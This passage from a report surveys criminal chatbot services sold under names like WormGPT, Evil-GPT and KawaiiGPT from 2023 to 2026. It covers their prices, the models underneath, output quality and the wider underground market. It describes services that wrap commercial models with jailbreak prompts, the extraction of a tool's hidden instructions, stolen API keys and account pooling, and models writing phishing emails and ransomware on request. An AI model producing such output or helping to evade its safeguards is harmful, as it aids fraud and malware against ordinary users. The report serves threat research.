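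The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services. A shop selling a tool called BLACKHATGPT took their money and sent nothing, like the WormGPT and FraudGPT shops. DarkBERT's seller grew suspicious when the researchers asked what the tool could do, and refused to deal with them.

| Service | Price | What it ran on | State in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | Working |
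| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | Working |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Working |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 | Working |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Website gone |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Website gone |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | Model withdrawn |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Model withdrawn |
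| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Model withdrawn |

None of the nine seems to have used a model its seller had trained. Six ran on OpenAI's models. Two of these, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT, used no jailbreak because the older Davinci models they ran on answered malicious requests without one. The DarkGPT in the table may not be the one from Telegram, since their prices are very different and a HackForums user had announced a tool of that name in March 2023.

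The identifications of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT are firmer than those of DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, because the researchers could read the source code of the first two. For the other three, they trained a program to recognise which of six models had written an answer, and it was right about 87 percent of the time in tests. The program could not have recognised a model outside those six, but its results agreed with what the sellers had said and with the data the services sent. GPT-J, the model Last said he used, was one of the six and matched none of the three services.

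Price was a poor indicator of quality. When Lin and colleagues asked for malicious code, 57 percent of the answers from the $10 Evil-GPT contained code that compiled, compared with 22 percent for BadGPT and 5 percent for XXXGPT. The nine services produced 50 programs meant to exploit two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software. Of these, 22 compiled, but none worked against a test copy.

The tools' phishing emails were also less impressive than SlashNext had made WormGPT's sound. Lin and colleagues showed 83 people in the United States a mix of genuine emails, phishing emails from criminal AI tools, and phishing emails from before the release of GPT-3.5. The participants recognised 78 percent of the AI-written phishing emails and 69 percent of the older ones. They also mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing, so they were probably more suspicious than people reading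 their own mail. Even so, the results don't support the idea that these tools wrote unusually persuasive messages in 2023.

Five of the nine services had stopped working by March 2024. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped on 4 January, when OpenAI withdrew the Davinci models they relied on. OpenAI was retiring old products and may not have known that these criminal services used them.

### The search for real attacks

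Lin and colleagues also looked for evidence that criminals had used output from these services. They found none, but their search could have missed a great deal.

For malicious code, they calculated each sample's hash, a short string derived from a file's exact contents, and looked it up in VirusTotal, a service that keeps records of suspicious files. Changing a single character in a file changes its hash. Language models usually word their answers differently each time, so the same service could have given a criminal nearly the same program without the hashes matching.

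For phishing, the researchers measured how closely their samples resembled 71 real emails and 36,343 real web pages. They set the threshold for a match at 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical. The closest email scored 0.64 and the closest page 0.84, so none matched. This method can catch reworded copies, but 71 emails are a tiny sample of the world's phishing, and the researchers could compare the real emails and pages only with answers to their own prompts. The test did not cover the tools they never received, including FraudGPT.

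### Two tools on Mixtral and Grok

Sellers kept using WormGPT's name long after most of its first rivals had gone. In 2024, SOCRadar found a forum listing for "WormGPT 3.0". The version number meant little, since the shop that Lin and colleagues paid in 2023 was already selling a "v4".

In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025), working for the security company Cato Networks, examined two tools that used the WormGPT name. Their sellers advertised them on BreachForums, a forum known for trade in stolen data, on 26 October 2024 and 25 February 2025. Customers used both through Telegram, where the older tool's channel had about 7,500 members. Each tool wrote a phishing email and a password-stealing script when Simonovich asked.

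He identified the underlying models by getting the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions and details of their design. The older tool ran on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, and the newer one was a wrapper around Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. A chatbot's description of itself can be wrong, so this is weaker evidence than source code. But the older tool's instructions named Mixtral, and the technical details it gave fitted that model.

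Mistral had released Mixtral for download, so the seller of the Mixtral tool may not have needed an account with the company. The Grok tool depended on xAI's API, so xAI could have cut it off. SOCRadar later wrote that neither tool involved new training, but Simonovich thought the Mixtral tool probably did. A few days after he first extracted the Grok tool's instructions, he found a new version in which the seller had tried to stop the chatbot from revealing them.

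In CyberScoop's *Uncensored AI tool traced to Mistral xAI Grok*, "WormGPTs" was already a general word for uncensored tools of this kind.

### WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT

Unit 42 described another tool, which it called WormGPT 4 after the name of the Telegram channel that sold it. The sales campaign began around 27 September 2025, and the channel had 571 subscribers when Unit 42 looked. Access cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life.

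Lifetime access cost $220, only $45 more than a single year, and included the full source code. Last had asked €5,000 for a private installation of the original. At $220, the tool was more likely a wrapper or a model that anyone can download than one that someone had paid to train. The developers would neither confirm nor deny that they relied on jailbreaks, and Unit 42 did not establish which model they used.

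Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a program that encrypts a victim's files and for a ransom note, and received both at once. It described the program as functional in one part of its report and rudimentary in another. It did not report whether antivirus software caught the program, or whether an ordinary chatbot would have refused the request. The results therefore show that WormGPT 4 would help with a crime, but not how much a buyer gained by paying for it. SlashNext's test of the original WormGPT had the same gap.

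Unit 42 first saw KawaiiGPT, a free tool with a cheerful cartoon persona, in July 2025. It took less than five minutes to install in Unit 42's tests. It wrote a phishing email in the name of a bank, a ransom note, and simple scripts for moving through a network and stealing emails. Its developer reported more than 500 registered users, but nobody outside the project has checked that figure.

The developer said that KawaiiGPT was a custom model, and Unit 42 left open whether this was true. The claim is probably false, because a program that installs so quickly is unlikely to contain a large language model, and the developer mentioned work involving Grok and Claude, two commercial models, in an update that Unit 42 reproduced.

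No published report links the sellers of any of these later tools to Morais. Police had arrested the defendant in the Portuguese case months before WormGPT 4 went on sale.

### A purchase and an alleged leak

In April 2026, SOCRadar described buying a WormGPT-named tool from a public website. Unlike Lin and colleagues, its researchers received what they had paid for, through a Telegram bot within about an hour. The tool wrote a fake login page and a program for recording keystrokes that the researchers said anyone could easily find on the web. Its attempt at ransomware hardly worked. They called the experience "mediocre at best".

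Two months earlier, a BreachForums user had posted what he claimed was the customer database of a website using the WormGPT name. SOCRadar reported that it supposedly covered more than 19,000 users and included email addresses and payment data. The website's operators have not confirmed the leak. Zimmermann's *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* cites an assessment by the news site Cybernews that the sample was consistent with real user records.

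If the database is genuine, this one website attracted nearly a hundred times as many users as Morais claimed for the original. Some of the 19,000 may have been journalists, researchers or curious people drawn by the famous name rather than criminals, and the reports do not say how many had paid.

### Did criminals need their own model?

Unit 42 argues that WormGPT established "the blueprint, the demand and the brand" for malicious language models. In 2023, by contrast, Sancho and Ciancaglini thought criminals had no real need for a model of their own because ChatGPT already worked well enough.

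Both companies sell security products, and Unit 42's article promotes one of its parent company's services near the top. This is a reason to be cautious about its warning that such tools are "a new baseline for digital risk". Trend Micro, where Sancho and Ciancaglini worked, also profits from concern about cybercrime, though the two played down the criminal chatbots. They still wrote that ChatGPT had made it much easier to become a cybercriminal.

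Unit 42 is right about the brand. The sellers of WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and EscapeGPT all compared their products with WormGPT in 2023, and other sellers were still using its name three years later. The claim about demand is weaker, because HackForums members were already trading jailbreaks, announcing DarkGPT and selling CodeGPT before WormGPT went on sale. The later evidence favours Sancho and Ciancaglini on the technology, because almost every tool anyone has examined ran on a model from a legitimate developer.

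### The market in 2026

The seller of Xanthorox, another example, advertised it as a custom AI that ran on private servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, February 2026). Google then disabled the accounts behind it. The group concluded that criminals still wanted special tools but struggled to build their own models.

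Google Threat Intelligence Group described a black market in stolen API keys, the codes that identify which customer to bill for each request. A wrapper's seller who uses a stolen key can charge for the service while the key's owner pays for the computing. Sancho and Ciancaglini had suspected FraudGPT's seller of something similar.

In the May edition of its report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that criminals and state-backed hackers were still using commercial models. Some hid behind services that pool many accounts, or used software that registers new ones automatically. The group also reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. The group did not identify the model but thought it was not Gemini.

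In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, the academic researchers Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) also found that criminals had mostly adopted mainstream products. They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, where discussion of "dark AI" had declined since early 2024. Beginners had little use for AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts were already available. The researchers saw encouraging signs that guardrails were limiting new harms. They found little disruption on the technical side of cybercrime, but that finding may already be out of date, given the exploit Google reported two months later.

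*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large darknet forum. WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar names appeared only 109 times in about 373,000 posts and comments. The data begin in 2018 and leave out the forum's marketplace channels, so the count understates interest in the tools. But the study also found that generative AI in general was spreading quickly among members who exchanged technical knowledge, which makes the rarity of these names more significant.

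Google Cloud reported in November 2025 that the underground market for AI tools had matured that year, with several products that combined phishing, malware and other functions. Sophos' *AI in the underground* described advertisements from 2026 for criminal tools labelled as AI, but Sophos researchers had not checked whether the tools did what the sellers claimed.

Criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers may not appear in forum posts or Google's records. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* claims that this practice had become common by 2026 and that such users no longer needed to buy access on forums. If so, some of the decline in forum discussion could reflect a move to private computers rather than a loss of interest. Flashpoint sells intelligence about criminal activity, and its claim is hard to test because people who run a model privately have no need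 to post about it.
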